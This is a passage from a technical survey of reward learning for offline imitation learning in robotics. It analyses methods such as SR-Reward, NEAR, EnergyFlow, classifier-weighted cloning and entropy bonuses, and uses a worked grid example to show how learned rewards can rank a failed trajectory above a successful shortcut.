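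On simulated movement tasks with 1 to 11 demonstrations, Noise-Guided Transport reached expert performance and outperformed the other methods. One of those methods was a version of RED that used only the first term of the loss, so the result supports the view that negative examples help. However, all the policies trained with these rewards could practise, and a policy that tries a bad action with an inflated reward can generate the negative example that corrects it.

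An offline learner cannot do this. The closest substitute would be to raise the error on the unlabelled data, but some of those recordings may be successful. Training would then lower the reward for useful off-expert trajectories as well as failures, as it does with a classifier.

### Rewards from visit frequency

Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, use artificial negative examples instead. Their reward is based on the *successor representation*, which gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair after starting from a given one:

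M(s, a, s′, a′) = E[Σₜ γᵗ·1(sₜ = s′, aₜ = a′) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a].

The term 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Like value estimates in reinforcement learning, these counts satisfy a *Bellman equation*, which relates a quantity at one step to the same quantity at the next. The count from the present pair is 1 for the pair itself, plus γ times the count from the next pair.

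There are too many continuous states and actions to count separately, so SR-Reward uses features φ(s, a) instead. These combine the action with a network's summary of the state. The Bellman equation becomes

M(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ·E[M(s′, a′)].

M(s, a) is now a vector, and each entry is the expected discounted sum of one feature from this point on. A network learns it from successive pairs in the demonstrations. The reward is the length of the vector, ‖M(s, a)‖, and a penalty in training discourages values above 1.

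This length depends on what happens after starting from the pair, so it isn't quite a measure of how often the expert visited the pair, which is how Azad and colleagues interpret it. Suppose a demonstration goes from A to B to C, with one feature per state, γ = 0.9 and no penalty. If the recording stops on reaching C, then M(A) is (1, 0.9, 0.81), and the rewards at A, B and C are 1.57, 1.35 and 1.00. If the expert stays at C indefinitely, the rewards are about 8.2, 9.1 and 10. The reward can therefore fall or rise on the way to the goal, depending on when the recording stops. Azad and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis of this use of the length to future work.

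The Bellman equation constrains the network only at state-action pairs that occur in the demonstrations. Elsewhere the network extrapolates, and Azad and colleagues found that the resulting rewards could be much too high. In a toy maze, they trained the network on ten paths that curved anticlockwise towards a goal. Without any correction, it gave high rewards to pairs well away from those paths.

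### Noisy copies as artificial failures

To correct this, SR-Reward uses *negative sampling*. Training adds random noise to the states and actions in the demonstrations, and pushes the reward of each noisy copy towards

exp(−distance/σ²) × (reward of the original pair),

where the distance is between the features of the copy and those of the original. A smaller σ makes the reward fall more steeply. With the value of 0.3 used for the robot-hand tasks, a distance of 0.1 cuts the reward to about a third, and a distance of 0.3 cuts it to less than 4%. In the running tasks σ is 3, and a distance of 1 leaves 89% of the reward.

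The reward is now low near the demonstrations by design. The penalty depends only on distance, so a small change that makes the movement faster lowers the reward as much as a change of the same size that makes it fail. Azad and colleagues recommend matching the noise to the natural variation in the expert data and warn that too small a σ can suppress useful behaviour that differs only slightly from the expert's.

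Negative sampling removed much of the excess reward in the maze. In a second test, Azad and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to expert trajectories from Relocate, a D4RL robot-hand task, and computed their returns under the learned reward. Without negative sampling, even heavy noise lowered the returns only modestly. With it, the returns dropped at the lowest noise level and then fell steeply. The test shows that negative sampling made the reward sensitive to deviations from the expert. It doesn't show that the reward distinguishes harmful deviations from harmless ones, because nobody ran the noisy trajectories in the simulator.

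The policies performed well. The table compares cloning with SparseQL, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, using either SR-Reward or the true rewards. The last three tasks come from ManiSkill2, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks whose data have no true rewards. The scores are means over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Task | Cloning | SR-Reward | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 71.4 ± 15.0 | 74.5 ± 7.9 | 84.0 ± 13.8 |
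| Door | 76.9 ± 21.8 | 104.1 ± 1.6 | 78.3 ± 24.0 |
| Hammer | 114.3 ± 4.6 | 117.2 ± 3.7 | 71.3 ± 18.5 |
| PickCube | 91.8 ± 4.2 | 96.7 ± 2.2 | – |
| StackCube | 51.4 ± 4.0 | 71.0 ± 18.4 | – |
| TurnFaucet | 20.3 ± 1.3 | 51.6 ± 9.4 | – |

Among the three arm tasks, the gains over cloning were largest on StackCube and TurnFaucet, which need more precision than PickCube. On two of the robot-hand tasks, SR-Reward did better than the true rewards. These are good results for a reward that favours staying close to the expert, but the datasets in the table contain only expert demonstrations, so the results don't show whether the reward would undervalue other routes or recoveries in unlabelled data.

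Part of the gain may come from the noisy copies, since SR-Reward also uses them to train the policy. It pairs each copy with the next state from the original recording, as if a slightly displaced robot always returned to the expert's path. On the three arm tasks, scores with negative sampling were similar to or higher than scores without it, depending on the task.

Azad and colleagues say that the correction works only near the demonstrations, where the noisy copies lie. Further away, the reward may still be too high. They tested this by letting a HalfCheetah policy practise with a reward learned offline. Even when that reward was learned with negative sampling, the policy did much worse than one that practised with the true reward.

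They conclude that SR-Reward suits offline learning better, because an offline learner explores little. That is reasonable when all the data come from the expert. But a large set of unlabelled recordings can contain states as far from the demonstrations as those a practising robot reaches. Labelling the set with SR-Reward would probably have the same problem, and a badly failed attempt could score higher than one that differed only slightly from the expert's.

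### Widening the slope

The noise in SR-Reward reaches only a short distance. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, use much larger amounts of noise so that the reward slopes towards the expert from further away. NEAR is an *energy-based* method, which describes the probability of a transition x by a number E(x), its energy:

p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z,

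where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Common expert transitions have low energy, so −E can serve as a reward.

To learn the energy, NEAR adds noise with standard deviation σ to expert transitions. It then trains a network so that the slope of its output points from each noisy copy back to the original. The network in effect learns a blurred version of the expert's distribution. For a single expert point, the blurred log-probability at distance d is −d²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its slope towards the expert is d/σ².

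At a distance of 5, the slope is 5 when σ is 1 and 0.0125 when σ is 20, so in theory the narrow blur gives much stronger guidance. But in one dimension, fewer than one noisy copy in a million lands that far away when σ is 1, so in practice the network has no training examples there and has to extrapolate. When σ is 20, about four in five copies land beyond that distance, so the reward gives weaker guidance but the network has examples to learn it from.

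NEAR uses 50 noise levels, from 20 down to 0.01. The policy starts training at the highest level and moves to a lower one when its average return improves enough, or back up if the return falls. Diwan and colleagues choose the highest level so that the noise covers whatever an untrained policy is likely to do. They describe the energy as ill-defined beyond the region the noise covers.

In their implementation, however, the output for each noise level σ is a single learned function divided by σ, so changing the level rescales the reward without changing which of two transitions scores higher. This may be why changing the level made no significant difference to walking and running, although it did help with a balancing pose.

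Within the blurred region, a useful trajectory that departs from the expert's gets a low reward because the method works as intended. Diwan and colleagues illustrate NEAR with a point that has to reach a target. The expert first passes through an L-shaped maze instead of going straight to the target, and the learned reward is higher along the expert's path. That is correct if the aim is to copy the path, but if a user only wants the point to reach the target, the reward would undervalue a more direct route.

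NEAR also needs a fair amount of expert data. Diwan and colleagues mainly tested it on simulated humanoids that learned from recordings of human movement, and compared it with Adversarial Motion Priors, which uses a classifier. With 74 recordings of walking, both methods had an average pose error of 0.51. With a single recording, NEAR's error was larger, at 0.66 against 0.41 for a mummy-style walk and 0.78 against 0.58 for a spinning kick. Diwan and colleagues explain that NEAR has to model the expert's whole distribution, while a classifier only has to separate two sets of data. This is a serious weakness for offline imitation, which often starts with a single demonstration.

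### Rewards recovered from a cloned policy

The rewards so far are low in unfamiliar states, or are meant to be. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward can also compare actions within a state without scoring the state itself. The paper starts from a *diffusion policy*, a type of cloned policy that generates an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. To do this, the policy learns the direction in which to change an action to make it more likely under the expert's policy π.

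The argument assumes that the expert chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q is the value of the action and α is a constant that controls how random the choices are. Then

log π(a | s) = Q(s, a)/α − log Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities in that state add up to 1. The diffusion policy learns how log π changes with the action. Z(s) doesn't depend on the action, so it has no effect on this slope. Working back from the slope therefore recovers Q(s, a) up to an unknown amount, c(s), that differs from state to state.

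As a result, the demonstrations can show which action is better in a given state, but not which state is better. Suppose α is 1 and two actions have values of 5 and 3 in one state, and 1 and −1 in another. The expert picks the better action 88% of the time in both states, so the choices don't show that the first state is more valuable. Labelling unlabelled data requires comparing states, such as one where an arm grips the right handle and one where it grips the wrong handle.

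Ji and colleagues' EnergyFlow learns an energy whose slope guides the diffusion policy. They used the negative of this energy as a reward to train policies by trial and error on two Robomimic arm tasks. With the raw energy, progress soon levelled off. Their explanation is that the policy could get reward by staying in states common in the demonstrations instead of moving towards the goal.

They then subtracted the average value of 16 random actions in the same state, which cancels the unknown c(s). In the example above, if the random actions have an average value halfway between the two, the better action gets a reward of 1 in both states. Policies trained on this *centred* reward performed nearly as well as those trained on a detailed, hand-designed reward. Adding a reward for completing the task improved performance further.

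Centring removes one reason for undervaluing off-expert trajectories, because an unfamiliar state no longer lowers the reward by itself. Approaching the drawer from the left could then earn as much reward as approaching it from the right. But pulling firmly at the wrong drawer could also earn as much as pulling at the right one, because the reward depends only on how an action compares with the others available at that moment.

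Behaviour outside the data also depends on how well the learned preferences extend to states the expert never visited. Ji and colleagues prove that if the learned slope is within η of the true slope everywhere, the error in comparing two actions is at most η times the distance between them. They consider this assumption mild because neural networks are smooth. Smoothness limits how quickly the error can grow but does not keep it small far from the data.

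Some evidence suggests that the preferences still hold at a moderate distance from the demonstrations. When Ji and colleagues moved the starting positions in Robomimic tasks away from those in the demonstrations, EnergyFlow's success rate fell less than that of an ordinary diffusion policy. They used the energy to choose actions directly, and did not test whether it would give sensible rewards to recordings made by other policies.

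## When does a successful trajectory score below a failed one?

A low reward away from the demonstrations does little harm if successful trajectories still score higher than failed ones. An invented example shows how this order can reverse. A robot on a grid starts at (0,0) and must reach (3,0). At each step, it moves one square or stays put. The expert takes a detour through (0,1), (1,1), (2,1) and (3,1), and reaches the goal on the fifth step. The straight route through (1,0) and (2,0) is open and takes three steps, but the expert never uses it.

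The unlabelled data consist of 100 trajectories of five steps each:

- 10 copy the detour.
- 45 take the shortcut and then stay at the goal for the last two steps.
- 45 move to (0,1) and stall there.

The true reward is 1 for every step that ends at the goal. The classifier's only input is the square on which a step ends. The demonstrations' steps end on five squares, with 20% on each. Of the 500 unlabelled steps, 235 end at (0,1) (225 from the stalls and 10 from the detours) and 145 end at the goal (135 from the shortcuts and 10 from the detours). For each square, the best classifier's reward is the share of expert steps that end there, divided by the sum of that share and the corresponding share of unlabelled steps.

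| Square | Share of demonstrations | Share of unlabelled data | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | 20% | 47% | 0.20/0.67 = 0.2985 |
| (1,1), (2,1) and (3,1), each | 20% | 2% | 0.20/0.22 = 0.9091 |
| (3,0), the goal | 20% | 29% | 0.20/0.49 = 0.4082 |
| (1,0) and (2,0), each | 0% | 9% | 0 |

Without discounting, the rewards add up as follows:

- Detour: 0.2985 + 3 × 0.9091 + 0.4082 = 3.43
- Stall: 5 × 0.2985 = 1.49
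- Shortcut: 0 + 0 + 3 × 0.4082 = 1.22

The next table compares these sums with the true return and with a simpler reward of 1 on any square the expert visited.

| Trajectory | Classifier reward | 1 on any expert square | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 3.43 | 5 | 1 |
| Stall | 1.49 | 5 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 1.22 | 3 | 3 |

The shortcut is the best trajectory but gets the lowest score under both learned rewards. An offline learner that keeps to moves in its data gets the most classifier reward over five steps by taking the detour, so it reaches the goal later than it could have. A learner free to try other moves could do worse. If it went to (1,1) and waited there, which is not in any recording, it would earn 0.2985 + 4 × 0.9091 = 3.93 and never reach the goal.

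The damage is greater if the learner can't train on the detour, which happens when the demonstrations contain no actions, as with video, and no unlabelled trajectory matches them. In the 90 remaining trajectories, half the steps end at (0,1) and 30% at the goal, so the reward is 0.20/0.70 = 0.286 at (0,1) and 0.20/0.50 = 0.40 at the goal. Stalling now earns 1.43 and the shortcut 1.20. The learner therefore moves to (0,1) and stays there, although half the trajectories in its data reach the goal.

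### What the reversal depends on

The classifier rewards the robot at every step it spends on a square. If each square gave a reward only on the first visit, the shortcut would score 0.41 and the stall 0.30. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same distinction for hand-written and generated rewards: bonuses at every step can favour long trajectories or delayed endings, while a one-time bonus for a milestone avoids this build-up but can still change which trajectory is preferred.

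The reversal also occurs only when the failures resemble the expert's behaviour. If the 45 failed trajectories had waited on a square that the expert never visited, they would have earned nothing, less than the shortcut's 1.22. Random failures are usually harmless in this way. The failures that can outscore a success begin correctly and then stop, as when an arm reaches the drawer handle but never pulls.

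A dataset with more successful trajectories can make the ranking worse. With 80 shortcuts, 10 detours and only 10 stalls, the shortcut's score falls to 0.86 and the stall's rises to 3.13. The many successes fill the goal square with unlabelled data, which lowers the reward there. With 37 shortcuts and 53 stalls, the shortcut scores slightly higher than the stall, 1.36 to 1.33.

Two obvious repairs still score the stall above the shortcut. Positive-unlabelled learning, with the share of hidden successes set to the 10% that copy the expert, scores the stall 0.213 and the shortcut 0.207. A classifier that also takes the action as input scores the stall 0.65 and the shortcut 0. The stall's score comes entirely from its first move, because the expert never waits at (0,1). The shortcut gets 0 because it contains no action that the expert took in the same state.

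Rewarding closeness to the expert conflicts with rewarding progress towards the goal when a failed trajectory stays close to the expert and a successful one does not. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar conflict in rewards that match a learner's video frames to those of a demonstration. One such method, dynamic time warping, keeps the frames in order but can match any number of learner frames to the same demonstration frame. In the paper's counterexample, a trajectory stuck at the second subgoal gets the same reward as one that completes every subgoal.

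Their alternative, ORCA, treats each demonstration frame as a subgoal and tracks how well the learner has covered the subgoals in order. To update a subgoal's coverage, it multiplies the previous subgoal's coverage by the probability that the learner is at this one now. It keeps the old value if the new one is lower, so coverage never falls. The reward is the coverage of all subgoals but the last, multiplied by the probability that the learner is at the last one now. Waiting at an early subgoal therefore earns little reward. On ten simulated arm tasks with mistimed demonstrations, learners that could practise reached an average normalised return of 0.50 with ORCA, against 0.11 with the best frame-matching method. ORCA still measures progress along the expert's route, which is right for assembling parts in a fixed order. The grid's shortcut skips four of the five demonstrated squares, so ORCA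 would give it little reward.

### Survival bias

In the grid, every trajectory lasts five steps. In many tasks, though, the episode ends when the robot reaches the goal or falls over, so trajectories differ in how many rewards they collect, and the sign of the reward matters. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examined two rewards commonly used with GAIL, where D is the classifier's probability that a state-action pair comes from the expert. Each extra step can raise the return under −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and lower it under log D, which is never positive.

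Their example has two states, A and B, and a goal. The expert goes from A to B to the goal. Another policy goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. The best classifier gives D = 1/2 for the step from A to B, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. With natural logarithms, the positive rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's return is 1.78 and the looping policy's is 2.44.

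Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, use the term *survival bias* for cases where a successful trajectory scores below a failed one. They consider an ideal classifier that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and nothing for any other. If the discount factor γ is above 0.618, an agent that follows the expert until the last step, and then alternates between wrong and right actions forever, gets more discounted reward than one that finishes. Discount factors used in practice are almost always higher.

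Survival bias can also make a poor reward look good. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a Hopper robot, whose episode ends when it falls, with rewards from an untrained classifier that gave 0.5 for everything. Without any demonstrations, the robot reached about a third of the expert's return and did better than cloning. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the same positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

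In the grid, survival bias makes the ranking much worse. Suppose reaching the goal ends the episode and no reward follows. The shortcuts now last three steps, and the unlabelled data contain 410 steps. The reward is 0.259 at (0,1) and 0.599 at the goal, so over five steps the stall earns 1.29 and the shortcut 0.60. If the algorithm treats the end of a stalled recording as an interruption, it also counts the rewards the robot could have collected by staying at (0,1). With γ = 0.99, stalling forever is then worth 0.259/0.01 = 25.9, while the detour is worth 3.45. The learner would stall even though it has recordings of the expert's route.

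Subtracting 1 from every reward reverses the bias. The five-step totals become −1.47 for the detour, −2.40 for the shortcut and −3.71 for the stall, so both successes now score above the failure. But an attempt that crashed on its first step would get −1, the highest score. Jena and colleagues call this *termination bias*. If all trajectories have the same length, subtracting a constant doesn't change their ranking.

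*DERAIL* (2020) has two small tasks that test for these biases. In both, an agent can move back and forth between two states or end the episode. The true reward is always +1 in the first task and always −1 in the second. An algorithm that favours early endings does badly on the first and well on the second, so testing on only one could hide the bias.

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by adding an artificial state that the agent enters when an episode ends, and learning a reward for it as for any other state. The classifier can then reward the agent for having finished if the expert also finishes. Letting the robot stay at the goal in the original grid has a similar effect. If it can stay there indefinitely and γ is 0.99, the detour scores 42.2, the shortcut 40.0 and the stall 29.9 under the original rewards. The shortcut scores higher than the stall whenever γ is above about 0.86. The reversal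 in the five-step example therefore depends on the short horizon as well as on the reward labels.

The remedy works less well when an episode can end in success or failure. In one of Jena and colleagues' tasks, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. The artificial end state is the same whichever door is opened, and Kostrikov and colleagues' method converged to poor policies in such tasks. Jena and colleagues propose the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. With their ideal classifier, neither looping nor quitting early scores higher than the expert's trajectory.

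The shortcut still scores below the stall when the reward can be positive or negative. With the original five-step data and a lower limit of 0.1 on the classifier's output, the stall scores −4.27 and the shortcut −5.51. The shortcut loses more on its two unfamiliar squares than its three steps at the goal can make up.

*Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang et al., 2020) multiplies the classifier's reward by RED's familiarity score, so that stopping at the goal, as the expert does, earns more than moving around it. In a simulated lunar landing task, agents trained with GAIL sometimes hovered at the goal, while the combined reward was higher for switching the engines off there. The multiplication can only lower rewards for unfamiliar behaviour, so it would not raise the score of a good route that the expert never took.

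### Rewarding a change instead of a level

Another way to remove the benefit of waiting is to reward the change in a quantity. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied a method now called *potential-based shaping*. It assigns each state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the true reward for a step from s to s′. They proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the potential. Over a trajectory of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted sum is

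γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

A robot gains reward when it enters a high-potential state and loses the same amount when it leaves, so going round in circles earns no extra reward.

Suppose that γ is 1, the start has a potential of 0, and every other square's potential is its classifier reward from the first table. The detour and the shortcut then both earn 0.41, and the stall earns 0.30. The total now depends only on where the trajectory ends, but the classifier's rewards still determine which endings score well. In the dataset with 80 shortcuts, the potential is 0.29 at the goal and 0.63 at (0,1), so the stall again scores highest.

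A potential that measures progress is more reliable. If the potential is minus the number of steps to the goal, it is −3 at the start, −4 at (0,1) and 0 at the goal. Both successful trajectories then earn 3 and the stall earns −1. This works because the potential is based on knowledge of the goal and the grid, which the demonstrations alone may not provide.

Ng and colleagues' guarantee applies to a term added to the true reward, but offline imitation has no true reward to add it to. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly treats additive shaping and reward replacement as separate categories. The difference shows up at the end of an episode. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the last potential has to be zero to keep the best policy unchanged, because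 no later step can cancel it.

If the potential is zero at every ending, successful and failed trajectories get the same total shaping reward. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) proves this for a navigation task in which an agent can reach a goal or die in lava. Both endings have a discounted shaping sum of 1, so only the task reward distinguishes them. A progress reward that replaces the true reward therefore has to give different endings different values, and it has no guarantee unless those values are right.

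Even with the true reward present, shaping can make a bad step look attractive. In the lava task, one version of the potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled to be −1 at the start. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava resets the potential to zero and earns a shaping reward of 0.5, while a step forward earns at most 0.12. The shaping rewards add up to the same total either way, but a learner that gives too much weight to immediate reward could learn to step into the lava.

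### The same effect in weighted cloning

Some methods avoid learning values by cloning the unlabelled data with a different weight for each action. They can't accumulate reward by waiting, but their weights also depend on resemblance to the expert. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, propose ISW-BC, which weights each state-action pair by

w(s, a) = expert share / share in the expert and unlabelled data combined.

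ISW-BC estimates this ratio with a classifier. Weighting the combined data by the ratio gives them the same distribution as the expert's data. In the grid, every move on the shortcut has weight 0, and so does waiting at (0,1). ISW-BC therefore ignores both and copies the detour, whereas the summed rewards are higher for the stall than for the shortcut.

Li and colleagues prove that if the classifier treats every state-action pair separately, ISW-BC is no better than cloning the demonstrations. As with flat rewards, expert-like samples found only in the unlabelled data then get 0, but a smoother classifier can give them positive weights. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023), an earlier version of the work, proves this benefit under the assumption that a linear boundary can separate samples collected by the expert's policy from the rest. The expert's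 policy would never take the shortcut, so the shortcut falls on the non-expert side of that boundary.

DWBC, from *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2022), filters less strictly. It weights unlabelled data by 1/(1 − d), where d is the classifier's output, kept between 0.1 and 0.9. The weights therefore range from 1.11 to 10, so the least expert-like data still count about a ninth as much as the most expert-like.

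That is often too little to preserve a good alternative. At the start of the grid, 55 unlabelled trajectories move up, as the expert does, and 45 move right along the shortcut. If the classifier is as confident as the limits allow, the total weights are 550 for moving up and 50 for moving right, a ratio of eleven to one. Most of the weight for moving up comes from trajectories that later stall.

Li and colleagues' earlier analysis gives a good reason to filter, since it shows that the harmful samples are wrong actions in states the expert visits. Of the 190 unlabelled actions at (0,1), 180 are to stay, so a policy that cloned everything would mostly wait there. Actions in states the expert never visits don't affect their bound, because a policy that copies the expert perfectly never reaches those states. But their analysis measures loss against the expert's return, so it doesn't count the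 benefit of a faster route. And a learner that starts or strays outside the demonstrated states needs the actions recorded there.

In *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this with one expert trajectory and 1,000 low-quality ones. In a medium-sized maze with a four-legged robot, DWBC had a normalised score of 0.2 and ISW-BC 6.4, while their own method, which selects actions by whether they lead to expert states, scored 64.6. On Hopper, however, DWBC scored 78.3 and ISW-BC 73.1, both above the new method's 68.9. Resemblance to the expert may be a better guide to hopping than to navigating a maze, where a robot can start or stray far from the demonstrated path.

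### When the ranking comes out right

Even a small share of demonstrations that solve the task differently can correct the ranking. If one demonstration in ten takes the grid's shortcut and then stays at the goal, and the unlabelled data are still the original 100 trajectories, the classifier reward is 0.18 at (1,0) and (2,0), 0.45 at the goal and 0.28 at (0,1). The shortcut then scores 1.72 and the stall 1.38. A few demonstrations of a different solution may therefore help more than many repetitions of the same one.

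The problem also disappears if the expert's route is the only good one. With a wall across (1,0), no shortcut succeeds, so the detour should rank first. Many precise tasks may come close to this. When putting a key into a lock, for example, most departures from the expert's movement are mistakes. But a user who has only the demonstrations can't tell whether other solutions are absent because they fail or because the expert never tried them.

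## What difference does entropy make?

In the grid example, a policy could earn reward by waiting on a square that the expert only passed through. Some methods discourage this by adding a bonus for spreading behaviour over many states. The usual measure of spread is *entropy*. If a policy spends a share q(s) of its time in state s, its entropy is

H(q) = −Σ q(s) log q(s).

With natural logarithms, the entropy of a policy's state distribution is 0 if the policy stays in one state and log n if it divides its time equally among n states.

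*Cross-entropy* involves two distributions. If the expert spends a share p(s) of its time in state s, the cross-entropy is

H(q, p) = −Σ q(s) log p(s).

It is high when the policy often visits states that are rare in the expert's behaviour.

### Two terms for matching the expert

Many imitation methods try to make the policy's occupancy q equal to the expert's occupancy p. A common measure of the difference is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is 0 only when the two are the same:

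KL(q, p) = Σ q(s) log(q(s)/p(s)).

Splitting the logarithm of the ratio gives

KL(q, p) = −Σ q(s) log p(s) + Σ q(s) log q(s) = H(q, p) − H(q).

So minimising the divergence means maximising the average of log p(s) plus the policy's own entropy. Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2020) build a method on this result in *Imitation with Neural Density Models*. Maximising the first term is ordinary reinforcement learning with log p(s) as the reward, which is peaked and needs only expert data. The second term is a bonus for *occupancy entropy*, the spread of the policy's behaviour over states, or over states and actions.

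Suppose the expert spends 60% of its time in one state, 39% in a second and 1% in a third. The rewards are then −0.51, −0.94 and −4.61. A policy that never leaves the first state gets a higher average reward (−0.51) than the expert (−0.72). Adding the entropies, 0 for the first policy and 0.72 for the expert, changes the totals to −0.51 and 0, so the expert scores higher.

In the drawer task, the human demonstrators paused at the handle. If they spent more time there than anywhere else, the best policy under the log-density reward alone would be to get to the handle and wait.

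*Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but almost every real sequence has about 600 heads. The paper's method, VIPER, trains a model to predict the next frame of expert videos and uses the log-probability of each new frame as a reward for a learner that can practise. Without a bonus for exploration, the policy's behaviour collapsed, and a larger bonus improved performance.

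In VIPER's robot-arm tasks, the video model also gave high probability to an arm that stood still, because consecutive frames of the demonstrations barely differed. The resulting policies rarely moved the arm, so Escontrela and colleagues needed another fix besides the entropy bonus. Training the video model on every fourth frame reduced the problem.

### A reward that changes with the policy

The two terms can also form a single reward, log(p(s)/q(s)), as Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019) explain in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*. This reward depends on the current policy, so if the policy concentrates on one state, q rises there and the reward falls. *PDM* (2026) uses a reward of this form to train legged robots and estimates the ratio with a discriminator.

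In offline imitation, the classifier usually compares the expert with the unlabelled data, whose occupancy u does not change as the policy learns. Its log-odds, which TAILO uses as a reward, are at best log(p(s)/u(s)). The average of this reward under the policy is

−KL(q, p) + KL(q, u).

Maximising this reward pulls the policy towards the expert and pushes it away from the unlabelled data. For example, if the unlabelled shares of the three states are 50%, 20% and 30%, the reward is now highest in the second state, where the expert data most outweigh the unlabelled data. A policy that always stays there earns 0.67, while the expert earns 0.34. Subtracting KL(q, u) as a penalty for leaving the unlabelled data would cancel the push away from them and restore the original aim.

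### How much entropy to add

A method can give the entropy bonus a weight a, so that it maximises

Σ q(s) log p(s) + a·H(q).

If the policy could divide its time among the states in any way, the best q would be proportional to p^(1/a), because setting the derivative to zero gives log q(s) = (log p(s))/a plus a constant. This is a case of the standard maximum-entropy solution, an exponential of weighted features, which Dai and Du (2026) derive in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*.

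| Entropy weight a | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.0002 |
| 1 (the expert's own shares) | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

At a = 2, the policy visits the rare state about seven times as often as the expert did, whether or not the state is useful. If the third state were two states, recovering from a slip and pulling at the wrong drawer, and the expert spent 0.5% of its time in each, the policy would spend 4.6% of its time in each.

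The grid from the previous section shows how this affects a useful shortcut. The expert spends a fifth of its steps on each of five squares, so the reward on each is log 0.2. On other squares p is 0, which would make the reward minus infinity, so we assume a density estimate of 0.01 there. The table compares policies that each always follow a single trajectory, including one that wanders over five different squares on neither route. The last three columns give the average reward plus a times the entropy.

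| Policy | Average reward | Entropy | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | −1.61 | 1.61 | 0.00 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| Stall | −1.61 | 0 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Shortcut | −2.81 | 0.95 | −1.86 | −0.91 | 0.04 |
| Wandering | −4.61 | 1.61 | −3.00 | −1.39 | 0.22 |

With a = 1, the bonus separates the expert's detour from the stall, but the shortcut still scores below the stall. With a = 2, the shortcut scores above the stall, and with a = 3, aimless wandering scores above the shortcut. The right weight depends on the task and isn't evident from the demonstrations.

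The scale of the reward matters too, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the entropy coefficient a. Many learned rewards lack the natural scale of a log-density, so the same entropy bonus can be strong with one reward and negligible with another.

The entropy bonus also does not correct the reward. *Diffusion Reward* (2023) reports that log-likelihood rewards such as VIPER's dropped sharply on videos that differed from the training videos, although both sets showed optimal behaviour. An entropy bonus might lead a learner to try the unfamiliar behaviour, but it would still receive the lower reward.

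### The entropy of actions

*Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* adds a different bonus, which rewards random action choices through the entropy of π(a | s) in each state the policy visits. The occupancy entropy over state-action pairs is the entropy over states plus the average of this action entropy.

Action entropy and occupancy entropy can differ greatly. In the grid, the detour always uses the same moves, so its action entropy is 0, but its entropy over squares is 1.61. Kim and colleagues describe a video game in which the player must make many purposeful decisions in a row to unlock new levels. Maximising only action entropy produces random play, which hardly ever gets past the early levels, while maximising occupancy entropy rewards reaching new ones.

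Action entropy can even favour bad states, as Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) show in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. In their example, actions are numbers between −1 and 1, and the first action leads to either a good state or a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 get a reward of 1 and all others get −20. In the bad state, every action gets −1.

Spreading actions evenly over an interval of width w gives an entropy of log w, which is negative when w is below 1. With an entropy weight of 1 and no discounting, the good state is worth about 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61, and the bad state −1 + log 2 = −0.31. The bad state is worth more because the choice of action makes no difference there. Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm, learned actions that led to the bad state, while an algorithm with a different objective learned the correct ones.

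Zhang and colleagues found similar failures in simulated control tasks that need precise actions, such as flying a quadrotor with realistic dynamics. They also point out that maximum-entropy methods do well on common benchmarks where robust exploration helps. Opening a drawer has elements of both, since many approaches may work but the grip has to be precise.

The reward determines which entropy belongs in the objective. *Energy-Based Imitation Learning* (2020) considers an expert whose trajectory probabilities are proportional to the environment's transition probabilities times exp(total reward). In the KL divergence between the policy's and the expert's trajectories, the transition probabilities cancel, leaving only the reward and the action entropy. Action entropy is therefore enough if, for example, the reward is the log of the expert's probability of taking an action in a given state.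 If the reward is the log of the expert's occupancy, the objective needs occupancy entropy for the policy to match the expert.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

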